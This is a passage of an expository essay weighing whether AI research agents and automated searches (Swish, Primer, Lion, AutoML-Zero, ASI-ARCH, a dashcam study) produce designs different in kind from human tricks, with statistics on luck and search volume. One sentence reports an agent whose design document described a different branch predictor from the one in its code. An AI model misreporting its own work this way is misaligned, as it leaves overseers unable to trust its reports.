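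A single failure is weak evidence about what novel designs usually achieve, and each agent had only one run per setting. The novelty labels came from Gemma 4 31B, a language model that was also one of the four agents tested. A model might overlook novelty that an expert would recognize, or mistake an obscure known trick for a new one. Still, the labeller saw only known policies in 71 submissions, which agrees with the neural-network results that current agents mostly recombine known ideas.

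### Agents that improved on human recipes

Familiar ideas can still produce good results. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, from Carnegie Mellon University, reports 1,197 trials on three training tasks, with no human choosing or repairing proposals during the search. The agents improved all three public starting recipes. They reduced a language model's bits per byte by 0.81% from a public record, trained an image classifier to 96% accuracy in 4.59% less time, and raised a small language model's score on CORE, a set of language tests, by 38.7%.

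Most human engineers would recognize the reasoning behind the last figure. An agent noticed that part of the model's attention was running on slow code, and changed the attention pattern so that all 12 layers could use a fast routine. The next agents used the saved time to train the model on much more text. Some of the gain could also be chance, because the baseline score came from a single run of the original recipe, but a difference of that size is unlikely to be mostly chance.

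Besides adjusting numbers, the agents proposed changes to the architecture in at least 157 of the trials, including failed ones. But the Carnegie Mellon researchers say that the agents combined and transferred known techniques, and that none of the trials contains an invention on the scale of the Transformer.

Their control runs also show how much the variety of proposals depends on human arrangements. They grouped proposals by similarity of wording and calculated an effective number of distinct ideas, exp(H), where

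H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and pᵢ is the share of proposals in group i. If all 200 proposals fell into one group, the result would be 1, and if every one had its own group, it would be 200. Ten agents with identical prompts scored 41.1. Ten with different specialities, such as optimization or data compression, scored 134.8. People had chosen those specialities before the run. Similar wording isn't the same as similar ideas, and telling agents to work on different topics will naturally make them use different words, but the specialists also found 16 improvements to the identical agents' 10.

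*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that agents can surpass human designs. In AIRA-Compose, the first of its two systems, 11 agents had 24 hours to search for ways to arrange basic network components. They tested candidates with millions of weights and then enlarged the best ones. The search produced 14 architectures. Some were variants of the Transformer, and others combined it with Mamba, an alternative to attention that carries a running summary of the text. At a billion weights, the best Transformer variant scored 2.4% higher than Llama 3.2, a human-designed model from Meta, on tasks given after training, and the best hybrid scored 3.8% higher.

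AIRA-Compose also allows a rough comparison between sources of design ideas. It adapts Composer, an earlier search framework from Meta that Acun, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built because researchers had been exploring mixed architectures by hand. According to Pepe and colleagues, one of the agents' Transformers improved with scale 71% faster than Composer's best Transformer, and one of their mixed designs 37% faster than Composer's best mixed design. Attributing that advantage to the language models would require running both searches with the same components, budget and evaluator.

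The second system, AIRA-Design, gave agents more freedom by asking them to write new attention mechanisms. On two tests with long documents, their designs came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human results. On a benchmark based on Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.968 bits per byte, below the published minimum. Agents beat Llama 3.2, a standard human-designed model, when they arranged existing parts, and came close to the best human results when they wrote new mechanisms. Those results are harder to match, since each is the best of many specialized attempts, while Llama 3.2 is one general-purpose model. Still, the pattern fits Yang and colleagues' finding that recombination works more reliably than invention.

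### Whether a stated reason can replace an intuition

Every trial in the Carnegie Mellon runs came with a written hypothesis. This looks like an improvement on human practice, since Shazeer offered no reason for SwiGLU. But a hypothesis replaces an intuition only if it helps choose good trials, predicts failures, and accurately describes what the agent did.

Ji and Ding's test with pairs of code changes showed that language models have some ability to choose. Most of their hypotheses still appear to be wrong, since only 45 of the 1,197 trials in the Carnegie Mellon logs, about 4%, set a new best score. But each success makes the next one harder, so a low rate doesn't prove that the models' reasons were poor. Nobody has measured how often human researchers would succeed from the same starting recipes.

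Wang and colleagues tested prediction more directly. In one setting, agents had to design a hardware component and predict its performance without access to a simulator. Their predictions had a median error between 81% and 99%, and the true result fell inside the agent's stated range at most 22% of the time. Most errors were overestimates. Of 56 designs that ran and met all the constraints, 31 did worse than the baseline, and the agent had predicted an improvement for 19 of those.

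GPT-5.5 also wrote small programs to rank its candidate designs. Their median agreement with the simulator was +0.20 on Kendall's τ, which without ties means 60% of pairs in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. Hardware may be a harder case than training code, which is probably more common in the text that language models learn from, and human architects did not take the same test. But an agent that ranks its own designs this poorly can't yet supply the part of intuition that warns of failure.

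A wrong reason can still be useful if the agent corrects it. In one ArchEval task, eight processors connected in a ring had to add up their numbers and share the total. GPT-5.5 tried a method with fewer steps, but in the simulator it took about four times as long as the baseline. In its notes, the agent attributed the slowdown to messages that had to travel a long way around the ring. It went back to the direct method and split the data into smaller pieces, and the result took 35.4% fewer cycles than the baseline. A good researcher would correct a mistaken intuition in the same way, although the agent needed a simulator to find the mistake.

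Other cases suggest that the written reason had little to do with the design. Five of the challenges differed only in the kind of communication the processors had to perform. GPT-5.5 chose among three methods to suit them, while the other three agents submitted the ring method every time. In another run, Gemma's design document described one kind of branch predictor, but its code contained a more complicated kind. Human researchers also write misleading accounts, as graduate student descent shows, so any stated reason needs checking against the code and the results.

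People also can't question an agent later in quite the way they could question a person. Each agent session in the Carnegie Mellon runs had a limited length, and the next session began with a selection from the log of earlier trials. If someone asked the same model a year later why it made an edit, it would have to work out an answer from that log, as any other reader would. The log has an advantage over human memory, because it includes the failed trials and the hypotheses the agents wrote before they had the results.

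### Training on the results of searches

Language models might rely less on human ideas if developers trained them on the results of their own searches. In most of the systems above, results reach the model through its prompt, which leaves the weights from its original training unchanged. Even so, those results have a large effect. When the Carnegie Mellon researchers hid the shared record of earlier trials, their agents found 3 improvements in 200 trials, compared with 16 when the record was available. Part of the difference came from agents that had no information about how close the recipe was to its time limit and kept exceeding it.

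Reinforcement learning would change the model's weights to make high-scoring proposals more likely. The model could then favour designs that no human paper recommends. Data for such training is accumulating. Wang and colleagues suggest that their records of agents' work could guide the next generation of agents, and the Carnegie Mellon researchers have released their logs.

AlphaZero shows that learning from outcomes can replace human examples completely, but a chess game always produces a result and takes very little computation. A single trial in the Carnegie Mellon language-model task uses up to ten minutes of training on eight H100 processors. Training for a million trials would take up to about 1.3 million processor-hours. That is expensive, though a cluster of 100,000 such processors could finish it in about 13 hours. Full-sized models would need far more computation per trial.

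Training on human papers also slows a model's departure from human designs, because reinforcement learning can only reward designs that the model proposes, and the model will mostly propose familiar ones. If it would suggest a certain kind of design once in a million attempts, the chance of seeing one in 10,000 trials is about 1%. Still, each round of training shifts what the model is likely to propose next, so small departures could add up over many rounds.

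Yang and colleagues' distance measure could detect this. Researchers could give a model the same tasks, with the same software around it, before and after training it on search results, and measure whether its designs move away from the human ones. They would also need to check whether the model's predictions improve, since MLEvolve moved away from human designs and still ranked last.

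## Designs that people and automated searches both reached

Language models learn from human papers, so the designs they propose are likely to look familiar. Between 2017 and 2023, researchers at Google ran searches without that source, in which proposals came from random mutation or from a small network that learned only from the scores of its own proposals. Several of the results were the same as designs that people had made by hand, or very close to them. This matters for the product test because if a person and a machine arrive at the same formula, any difference in kind has to lie in the formula's origin or its consequences.

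### Swish and SiLU

Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, looked for an activation function that would beat ReLU. They built every candidate from a "core unit":

b(u₁(x₁), u₂(x₂))

In the simplest case, x₁ and x₂ both equal x, the activation function's input. The functions u₁ and u₂ each change one number, for example by squaring it or taking its sine, and b combines the two results, for example by adding them. There were 25 options each for u₁ and u₂, and 10 for b. A single core unit can therefore produce at most 25 × 25 × 10 = 6,250 functions, few enough to try all of them. Chaining several units gives about 10¹² possibilities. The researchers searched these larger spaces with a controller, a network that generates a function one component at a time.

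The evaluator put each function into a small image classifier, trained it for 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and measured its accuracy on held-out images. Reinforcement learning then trained the controller on these scores. The best result, which the researchers named Swish, was

f(x) = x · σ(βx), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where β is either fixed or learned along with the weights. In networks that people had designed around ReLU, Swish did better than ReLU on all nine types of model tested. The size of the gain varied a good deal. On ImageNet, a large image benchmark, it raised the accuracy of a small network called MobileNet from 72.0% to 74.2%, but that of the larger Inception-v4 only from 79.2% to 79.3%. For another small network, Mobile NASNet-A, the paper gives the gain as 0.9 points in one place and 1.4 in another.

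Eight months earlier, Stefan Elfwing, Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya had proposed the same function with β = 1, which they called SiLU, in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They did not use an automated search. They had done well with an older kind of network, whose output was based on a quantity called energy, and they carried the idea over to ordinary networks that learned to play Tetris. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel also discuss x · σ(x) in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016), and report that it did worse than their GELU but usually better than ReLU. That remark may come from a later revision, so the SiLU paper is safer evidence that people found the function first.

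Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge that Swish with β = 1 is equivalent to SiLU. Only the adjustable β was new, and it made little difference in their own tests. On CIFAR-10, the version with β fixed at 1 did as well as the learned version or slightly better. Later surveys divide the credit in the same way. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes Swish as the first activation function found by automated search but attributes the fixed version to Elfwing, and *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) lists Swish as the adaptive variant of SiLU. Many current language models use SwiGLU, which is named after Swish but uses the fixed version in its gate, so they contain a function that people had written down before the search found it.

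The match is less impressive because the people who designed the search had supplied nearly the whole answer. One of the ten options they included for b was σ(x₁) · x₂, which multiplies one input by a gate computed from the other and is SiLU when both inputs are x. Gates of this kind had been common in neural networks for years.

### Primer and squared ReLU

*Primer* (So et al., 2021) describes a later search that worked with smaller parts. It represented one layer of a Transformer as a program in TensorFlow, a library for building neural networks, and used an evolutionary algorithm to edit the program's instructions. These were basic operations such as adding, taking a logarithm or multiplying by a table of weights. Attention wasn't among them, but a program could build it from them.

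In each cycle, the search mutated the best of a few programs picked at random and discarded the oldest program in its population. A program's score was its perplexity on a standard text benchmark after a fixed amount of training. The search went through about 25,000 programs. Because 78% of random programs as long as a Transformer broke down numerically within five minutes of training, So and colleagues filled the initial population with copies of the human-designed Transformer.

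Two changes produced most of the improvement in the winning design, Primer. One squares the output of ReLU, so the activation function becomes max(x, 0)². An input of 3 gives 9, and an input of −3 gives 0. The other adds a short convolution to attention. For each word, attention computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers, and compares queries with keys to determine how much of each word's value to use. The convolution blends every number in these lists with the corresponding numbers for the two preceding words.

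With 537 million weights, Primer matched the final quality of T5, an earlier Google design, using 4.2 times less computation. Much of that saving comes from the age of the baseline. A Transformer that So and colleagues trained with newer human improvements, including SwiGLU, reached T5's final quality in 4,600 chip-hours, compared with 3,800 for Primer and 15,700 for T5. Primer had a larger advantage in a longer comparison, where it needed 8,300 chip-hours to match the quality that the improved Transformer reached in 16,500. At 1.9 billion weights, Primer used a third of the computation to match a Transformer resembling GPT-3, but that baseline had GELU rather than SwiGLU.

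People had made both of Primer's main parts before, though not in these positions. Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield had studied powers of ReLU in 2016, in networks that store memories. Other researchers had put convolutions similar to Primer's into Transformers for text and speech. Squared ReLU is a ReLU gate with shared weights, so it is closely related to the gated layers that Shazeer, a co-author of *Primer*, had tried by hand a year earlier. So and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had shown that squared ReLU helps a Transformer or had put the convolution at the same point in attention.

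SwiGLU is still the usual choice in open language models, but the 2026 comparison by Zhao and colleagues suggests that squared ReLU remains competitive.

### Lion and sign-based optimizers

Lion is a machine-found optimizer that Google has used in a commercial product, the system that predicts clicks on its search advertisements. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, found it by searching for a replacement for AdamW, the most widely used optimizer at the time. For each weight, AdamW stores a running average of the gradient, called the momentum, and a second running average of the squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second to set the size of the step. Lion stores only the momentum m. With g as the current gradient, θ as the weights and η as the learning rate, one step is

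c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

θ ← θ − η(sign(c) + λθ)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

The first line mixes the momentum with the current gradient. The second keeps only the sign of the mixture, so values of 0.001 and 5 move a weight by the same amount. The weight decay term, λθ, pulls every weight slightly towards zero. The third line updates the momentum for the next step. By default β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.99, so the momentum changes slowly and the newest gradient counts for more in the step than in the momentum. Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average instead of two. To train one image classifier with a batch of 4,096 images, AdamW needed at least 16 chips and Lion needed 8.

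The search space consisted of short programs built from about 45 mathematical functions. A mutation inserted a statement, deleted one or changed an input. The evolutionary search started from AdamW and scored each program on tiny vision or language models that took up to 20 minutes to train on one chip. One run generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but trained with only 20,000 to 30,000 of them, because software detected programs that were equivalent to earlier ones. The full search ran five times and then continued from the best program, using about 3,000 chip-days in total. As a check, the researchers tried more than two million random programs, and the best was much worse than AdamW.

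The raw winning program had 21 statements. Some did nothing, such as one that took the cosine of a constant and stored it where no later step read it. Software removed these, leaving 12. People then reduced those to six, mainly through the changes below.

| Statements in the shorter program | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Limit the size of the gradient, then take its arcsine | Deleted them, because quality did not drop |
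| Square the momentum, take the square root, divide the momentum by the result | Replaced them with sign(m) |
| Update two running values, with factors of about 0.9 and 1.1 | Merged them into one momentum with a factor of 0.99 |
| Take the hyperbolic cosine of the update | Deleted it, because the next step overwrites the result |

The second row shows how much of Lion came from its starting point, AdamW, which divides the momentum by the square root of an average of squares. The winning program divides the momentum by the square root of its own square. That is its absolute value, so the result is +1 or −1 for any nonzero momentum. The function sign() was available, but the search produced the same result by altering a line that people had written.

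Lion's published default of 0.99, in the third row, is partly the result of a human decision to round. It comes from multiplying factors of 0.9 and 1.1, but the second factor in the raw program was 1.109, which gives about 0.998. With 0.998, momentum would average over several hundred steps instead of about 100.

People had been making sign-based optimizers long before Lion. Rprop, from 1993, and signSGD, from 2018, both use the sign of the gradient, and signSGD also has a version with momentum. signSGD was designed to reduce the data that machines send each other when they train a network together, and it did worse than other methods on image classification. Unlike these optimizers, Lion uses different averaging factors for the step and for the stored momentum.

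Chen and colleagues measured the effect of Lion's second factor by using the same factor for both the update and the stored momentum. An image classifier trained this way reached 79.5% accuracy with a factor of 0.9 and 79.9% with 0.99, compared with 80.1% for AdamW and 80.8% for standard Lion. The second factor therefore accounts for all of Lion's lead over AdamW in this test. Nobody seems to have published Lion's combination before, but NAdam, an established optimizer designed by people, already mixed the current gradient with the momentum in a similar way. A researcher who combined signSGD with NAdam's idea would have come very close to Lion, so Lion is weak evidence that the search went beyond human reach.

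Lion's advantage also depends on the task. It needed as little as a fifth of the computation AdamW did to train image classifiers on a very large dataset. But when the researchers trained language models of up to 7.5 billion weights, they saw no difference in perplexity between Lion and Adafactor, a hand-made optimizer that uses less memory than AdamW. They expect Lion to do no better than AdamW when each training step uses fewer than 64 examples.

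Recent surveys treat Lion, which an automated search found, as one optimizer among many, and people are now refining it as they refine each other's designs. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) highlights its low memory use. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) warns that the abrupt jump from −1 to +1 in Lion's updates can prevent some models from settling on a solution, and describes a variant, RLion, that uses a smooth arctangent curve instead.

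A second search also arrived at sign-based updates. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes an evolved optimizer that combines them with terms from Adam (AdamW's predecessor), and presents it as "convergent evidence" for the idea. The support is modest, because the search scored candidates on training runs of only 500 steps. Lion had also been public for more than two years, so the people who set up the search already knew that sign-based updates were promising.

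### AutoML-Zero and known techniques from basic operations

All three searches began with parts or programs that came from modern deep learning. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove most of that help. Each of their programs had one function to set up the memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from the answer. In the main experiment, all three functions began empty. The programs could use 65 operations of the kind people typically learn by the end of high school. The researchers excluded derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

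Useful programs are extremely rare in such a space. Even after the researchers had narrowed the choice of operations, only about one random program in ten million did as well as a standard method at the simple task of fitting a straight-line relationship.

Their best-known result is a two-layer neural network that learns by backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each weight contributed to an error. It came from a more restricted experiment, which the researchers designed around a solution they already knew. They generated the data with a two-layer network, offered only the operations such a network needs, and fixed the length of each function to match that solution. The search still had to put the instructions in order.

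The main experiment is stronger evidence. Programs had to tell apart two classes of small images, and nobody restricted them to the parts of a neural network. The best program used four techniques that people already knew. It added noise to its inputs, rescaled its gradients to a fixed length, predicted with the sum of all its past weights (which works like averaging them), and multiplied input values with each other, much as a gate multiplies two sets of numbers. It reached 84.1% accuracy on the test images, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network tuned with the same amount of computing.

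The techniques that the searches found depended on the task. When programs had little time to train, all 30 searches produced a learning rate that shrinks during training, as human schedules often do. Only 3 of 30 did when programs had more time. When training examples were scarce, 8 of 30 searches added noise inside the network, a known remedy, and none of the 30 control runs did. These comparisons make luck an unlikely explanation. At least some familiar techniques seem to be good answers to common problems, so any person or program that searches long enough may find them.

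Real and colleagues name no human precedent for one result, and they say they do not know why it happened. When programs had to sort images into ten classes, 24 of 30 searches set the learning rate by averaging the network's weights and transforming the result. None of the 30 control runs did this. The expression may have been used only because its value happened to suit the tasks. Real and colleagues found that this was sometimes true of odd expressions in other evolved programs, and that a tuned constant worked as well, but they don't report whether it was true here.

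### How much of the overlap people built in

The random mutations in these searches could not have copied human papers, so the resemblance must have another source. The problems may have so few good solutions that any competent search will find them. AutoML-Zero supports this explanation best, because its programs started with so little. Alternatively, people may have built in the resemblance when they chose the parts, the starting program and the tasks. Swish supports this second explanation, since the options given to its search nearly contained the answer, and so do Primer and Lion, which began as copies of human designs.

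The way people set up the searches also ruled out some designs. AutoML-Zero's programs handled one example at a time, so the search could not have found batch normalization, which needs the average over a group of examples. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search, which produced Lion, was biased towards the kinds of optimizer that had inspired it and lacked the functions needed for more advanced ones that also use the curvature of the loss.

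For these reasons, the matched cases are evidence on the product test only for the kind of search that produced them. They show that a design found by a machine can look like one found by a person, but not how often a less restricted search would find unfamiliar designs, because nobody ran one on full-sized models. Real and colleagues came closest, using very small networks, and most of the designs they could identify were already familiar.

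### Which machine-found designs become known

The famous results are a biased sample of what these searches produced, because people decided which designs to name, test further and publish, and they favoured the ones they could describe. Chen and colleagues say they chose Lion partly for its simplicity. They also searched over programs partly because people can analyze a program more easily than a neural network. In another run, with less training data, their search produced an optimizer that passes its steps through a sine function and scales the weight decay by how closely the weights line up with the gradient. They name no human counterpart for it and present it only in an appendix.

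The other searches also produced discoveries that researchers set aside or may have missed. Ramachandran and colleagues found that cos(x) − x beat ReLU in one image network, 75.2% to 74.2%, but lost to it in two others. They also found that max(x, σ(x)) matched or beat ReLU in all three, but set it aside because Swish had looked better in early tests. So and colleagues removed a step from Primer that multiplied some of its internal values by −1.12, because it made no difference. Real and colleagues had thousands of instructions to interpret and concentrated on fragments that reappeared in independent runs, so they could easily have missed a useful trick that evolved only once.

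This selection makes machine-found designs look more human than they are, but the discarded parts mostly contributed little to performance. Lion kept its quality after people removed the arcsine, and Real and colleagues confirmed by ablation that the techniques they recognized were useful. Ramachandran and colleagues found that complicated activation functions consistently did worse than simple ones, so they lost little by preferring a short formula. Primer is a partial exception, because one of its unusual parts, a set of learned multipliers inside attention, improved perplexity, but So and colleagues dropped it because it could not handle texts of varying length.

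The four papers also come from one circle of researchers, who favor short, readable results. Quoc Le co-authored all four. Searches by people with other preferences might have turned out differently.

Experts in a blind sorting test would probably identify Lion's raw program at once, since no person would compute a cosine and never use it. They would have much more trouble with the six-line version that people use. A fairer test would take the best program from every run, remove only the statements that have no effect, and mix the results with human optimizers written in the same notation. The search programs for this test may already exist, since Chen and colleagues compared 50 search runs in one experiment.

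## How many candidates are tried

Machines can search through more candidates than any person would have the patience to try. According to the argument from volume, this makes their designs different in kind from human tricks, even when the designs look familiar.

### Counts from people and machines

Human studies usually test few designs. Shazeer compared eight layers, and in the human baseline in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days on four existing methods. Automated searches were much larger even before they used language models. *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures* (Real, 2018) describes a Google search that began with 1,000 identical simple networks and tried thousands of mutated copies.

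Three newer searches used language models to propose candidates. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ASI-ARCH, which looked for better forms of linear attention. Linear attention takes less compute than standard attention and keeps a fixed-size summary of the text instead of every earlier word. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 agents running GPT-6 Astra that worked on the same problem and found a design called Context-First DeltaNet. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analyses a month of agent-run experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos.

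| Search | Proposer | Candidates tested | Time for one person at ten a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, 2020 | a researcher | 8 | 1 day |
| Context-First DeltaNet, 2026 | language models | 63 | just over a week |
| Karpathy's autoresearch, 2026 | a language model | 700 | 14 weeks |
| ASI-ARCH, 2025 | language models | 1,773 | about 8 months |
| Dashcam collisions, 2026 | language models | 10,469 | about 4 years |
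| Primer, 2021 | random mutation | about 25,000 | about 10 years |

A research group could match any of these counts, so on the test of origin the differences are of degree. The counts also don't rise over time. The largest search in the table is from 2021, and the smallest automated one is from October 2026. *FML-bench* (2026), which compares six research agents, allows each run only 100 steps.

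### How much luck adds to the best score

A larger search also gives luck more chances. Suppose N designs are equally good, and each score carries an independent, normally distributed error e with standard deviation s. The winner is then simply the design with the largest error. For any positive number t,

exp(t · E[max e]) ≤ E[exp(t · max e)] ≤ Σᵢ E[exp(t · eᵢ)] = N · exp(t²s²/2)

where E means the average over many repetitions. The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the second because the largest of several positive numbers cannot exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max e] ≤ (ln N)/t + ts²/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N)/s, which gives

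E[max e] ≤ s√(2 ln N)

On average, luck adds at most 2.8s to the best of 50 candidates, 3.9s to the best of 2,000 and 5.3s to the best of a million. Trying 20,000 times as many candidates therefore only about doubles this limit. In Shazeer's short runs, s was at most 0.010, so the best of a million equally good layers would lead by at most about 0.053 on average through luck alone. SwiGLU led by about 0.053 in a comparison of only eight layers.

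Real candidates differ in quality. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case. If the search scores its candidates on fresh data, the winner's measured gain overstates its true gain by

(1 − h²) σκ

Here σ is the spread of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the average maximum of as many standard normal errors as there are candidates (about 2.25 for 50). If h² is 0, all candidates are equally good and the winner's lead is entirely luck. If h² is one half, half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. A larger search therefore finds designs that are both better and luckier, though both effects grow slowly with the number of candidates.

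The slow growth applies when a search keeps only one winner. Karpathy's loop keeps every edit that improves the score, so the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of trials. *The Winner's Curse* gives the example of an edit that makes a model worse by one standard deviation of the noise. The edit would still pass about 16% of the time, and when it did, its measured effect would be better than its true effect by 1.53 standard deviations on average.

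Repeating runs is a simple remedy. Averaging four runs of every candidate halves the noise, so the best of a million would have about 2.4s of luck on average, slightly more than the 2.25s of the best of 50 single runs. Repeating only the finalists takes less compute. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) gave language models 60 noisy measurements to use on 160,000 candidates. It found that retesting reduced the loss from picking a lucky candidate, but that the agents misallocated their measurements. One of the older searches that Real describes in effect retested its candidates. It removed the oldest networks regardless of their scores, so an architecture survived only if it kept scoring well when the search trained it again.

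The search by Liu and colleagues shows why such checks matter even when few candidates are tried. They divided each design's improvement on each of three measures by a scale based on that measure's usual variability, then averaged the results. Context-First DeltaNet scored 1.04. If those scales were exact standard deviations and the errors were independent, luck alone could give the best of 63 equal designs an average score of up to 1.7. The researchers got better evidence by retraining the design with 1.3 billion weights and the same amount of computation as the baseline. It beat the baseline on all five measures, which would happen about 3% of the time if the two designs were equally good and the measures independent.

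### ASI-ARCH and its 105 architectures

"AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery", the first version of the ASI-ARCH paper, claimed 106 state-of-the-art architectures and the first scaling law for scientific discovery. The current version has a plainer title and claims 105 architectures. Some readers suspected that the designs all performed about equally and that the winners had scored higher by chance.

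ASI-ARCH first trained models with 20 million weights and tested them on 500 questions per benchmark. Of its 1,773 candidates, 1,350 beat DeltaNet, a linear attention design made by people. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of these with 340 million weights, counted 105 as state of the art, and trained the best five with 1.3 billion weights. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU hours. "State of the art" is a generous term for the 105, since *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which reports the same number of rounds and successes, says only that they surpassed the DeltaNet baseline.

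A success rate of 76% in the first stage doesn't rule out luck, because every candidate was compared with the same DeltaNet baseline score. If that score happened to be 0.7 standard deviations too low, about 76% of equally good designs would beat it. But the improvement in loss looks too large for chance. In a later run of 120 attempts, the best training loss was 4.10, compared with 4.39 for DeltaNet. That gap is 28 times the run-to-run variation Shazeer measured, although his models and data were different.

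The final comparison has a different weakness because all the models trained on the same 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), even though the five finalists processed them 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet. Given as much time as the finalists, DeltaNet could have trained on 21 to 48% more text. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving slower designs less text.

The best finalist beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points on the average of 14 accuracy tests, and the weakest by 0.07. Gated DeltaNet, a later human refinement, scored 0.58 below the original, and 0.47 of that came from a single test of yes-or-no questions. Since one test can move the average by about half a point, the best finalist's lead is only moderate evidence that its design is better. The five finalists' average gain was 0.77 points on the tests used during the search, but 0.29 on six tests that played no part in it.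 Selecting candidates that were partly lucky would produce such a drop, though the new tests may also just be less sensitive.

Xu and colleagues also report that the number of successful architectures grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. Any search with a constant success rate would produce linear growth, even one that picked designs at random from a fixed pool. The result shows that the search had not run out of designs that beat DeltaNet, but not that the designs kept getting better.

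### The 10,469 dashcam experiments

Li ran two agents, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for 27 days on up to 16 H100 processors. Each experiment combined a backbone (a pretrained network that turns video frames into numbers), an encoder that relates the frames over time, and choices about the loss and training. Six backbones, five encoders, four ways of pooling the results, three losses and 300 training setups make 108,000 discrete configurations. The agents explored 2.4% of them.

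Li wanted to know whether the agents were really choosing architectures or just tuning settings. He grouped runs by backbone and encoder and calculated

η² = variation between groups / total variation

Architecture explained 94% of the differences in score across the 838 runs that finished after the last bug fix. The groups had very different sizes, and when Li took ten runs from each, the share fell to 50%. Within the best backbone, V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5%. Most of the effect therefore came from choosing the right ready-made network.

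The 94% reflects large differences in quality among the options in the search space. Those differences would exist no matter who or what proposed the configurations, so the figure also doesn't measure the agents' skill. When Li used randomly chosen configurations on a second collision dataset, architecture still explained 75% of the variation.

His comparison with random search is more informative about the agents. After 50 trials, the agents' best average precision, a score that reflects both missed collisions and false alarms, was 0.985. The best of 50 configurations drawn uniformly from the whole space scored 0.965. The random search stopped at 172 trials, and Li estimates that it would have levelled off at 0.976, compared with 0.994 for the agents. He reports 0.9245 as the best score of the entire campaign, so these scores must be on a different scale, and the gap between the agents and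 random search is safer to use than the absolute values.

Random draws from the configurations the agents had proposed did slightly better than the agents themselves, at 0.988 after 50 trials. This isn't surprising, because shuffling moves some of the agents' later proposals to the front. The result suggests that the agents mainly contributed a good pool of candidates, and that the order in which they tried them added little.

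Random search did well because it had few options to choose from. With six backbones, 50 random trials include V-JEPA 2, a video network, about eight times, and the best pair of backbone and encoder turns up at least once in 82% of searches. The agents spent their first ten days on backbones for still images, but they had to think of trying a video network, while the random search had a list that already included V-JEPA 2.

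The total of 10,469 experiments also overstates how much the search revealed. A data leak affected 8,730 experiments, and other bugs caused the program to ignore the requested loss and pooling method. Only 3,003 experiments came after the last fix. A person who ran ten trials a day might have noticed sooner that changing the loss made no difference.

### Random search as a baseline

A search may find a good design because of the search space and the number of trials rather than because of the proposer. The standard test is to give random search the same budget. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) pointed out that early work on architecture search often failed to do this. The random baselines in two leading papers had tried 1, 8 or 24 architectures.

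Li and Talwalkar tested random search more fairly. Their program trained many random architectures briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated the process. It tried more than 300 architectures for a small language model in two GPU days. The best had a perplexity of 56.4, compared with a published 56.3 for ENAS, a leading search method of the time. On CIFAR-10, random search had an error of 2.85%, and ENAS had 2.89%. On the language task, DARTS, a newer method, did better than this version of random search, with a perplexity of 55.7, and a network designed by people did best, with 54.4.

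Li and Talwalkar also tested a random search in which all candidates shared one set of weights, so each trial took much less compute. It scored 55.5, better than DARTS, but got a worse score of 56.5 when they repeated it with different random numbers. That one-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between the methods.

With language models, a simple baseline can now be to ask a model for many independent programs and keep the best. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that this method competes with elaborate systems that evolve programs over many generations, so some of what those systems achieve comes from the number of programs tried and the model's prior knowledge.

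Comparisons with older tuning methods give mixed results. On Karpathy's task, *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) found that classical methods beat language models when both could change only a fixed list of settings. An agent that edited the code itself was competitive, but the classical methods reached a similar result about four times faster. The language models tested were small, so stronger ones might do better. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) gave classical tuning and autoresearch 50 trials each, and tuning matched or beat autoresearch on three of four datasets. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) compared an agent with random architecture search on molecules, proteins and ordinary text, and found a statistically significant advantage only on molecules.

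Agents have more of an advantage when the useful change lies outside the list of settings. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) started from 20 published scientific models, half of which their developers had already tuned. An agent that could use standard tuning tools but couldn't change the model's structure or loss recovered only a small fraction of the gain that unrestricted agents made. No amount of tuning would produce the rest, because tuning doesn't search over changes to structure or loss.

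### The research field's own search volume

Nobody has counted how many designs the whole field has tried, but the number can be roughly estimated from ASI-ARCH's knowledge base, which drew on about 100 seminal papers on linear attention. If each team trained 10 to 50 variants, including those it never published, those papers represent 1,000 to 5,000 trials, about as many as ASI-ARCH ran. Counting lesser-known papers and abandoned projects could multiply that by ten.

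If deep learning researchers publish 10,000 papers a year and try 20 variants for each, the field runs 200,000 trials a year. Both inputs are guesses, but the total would have to be about 20 times too high for the dashcam study to match the field's trials in one year.

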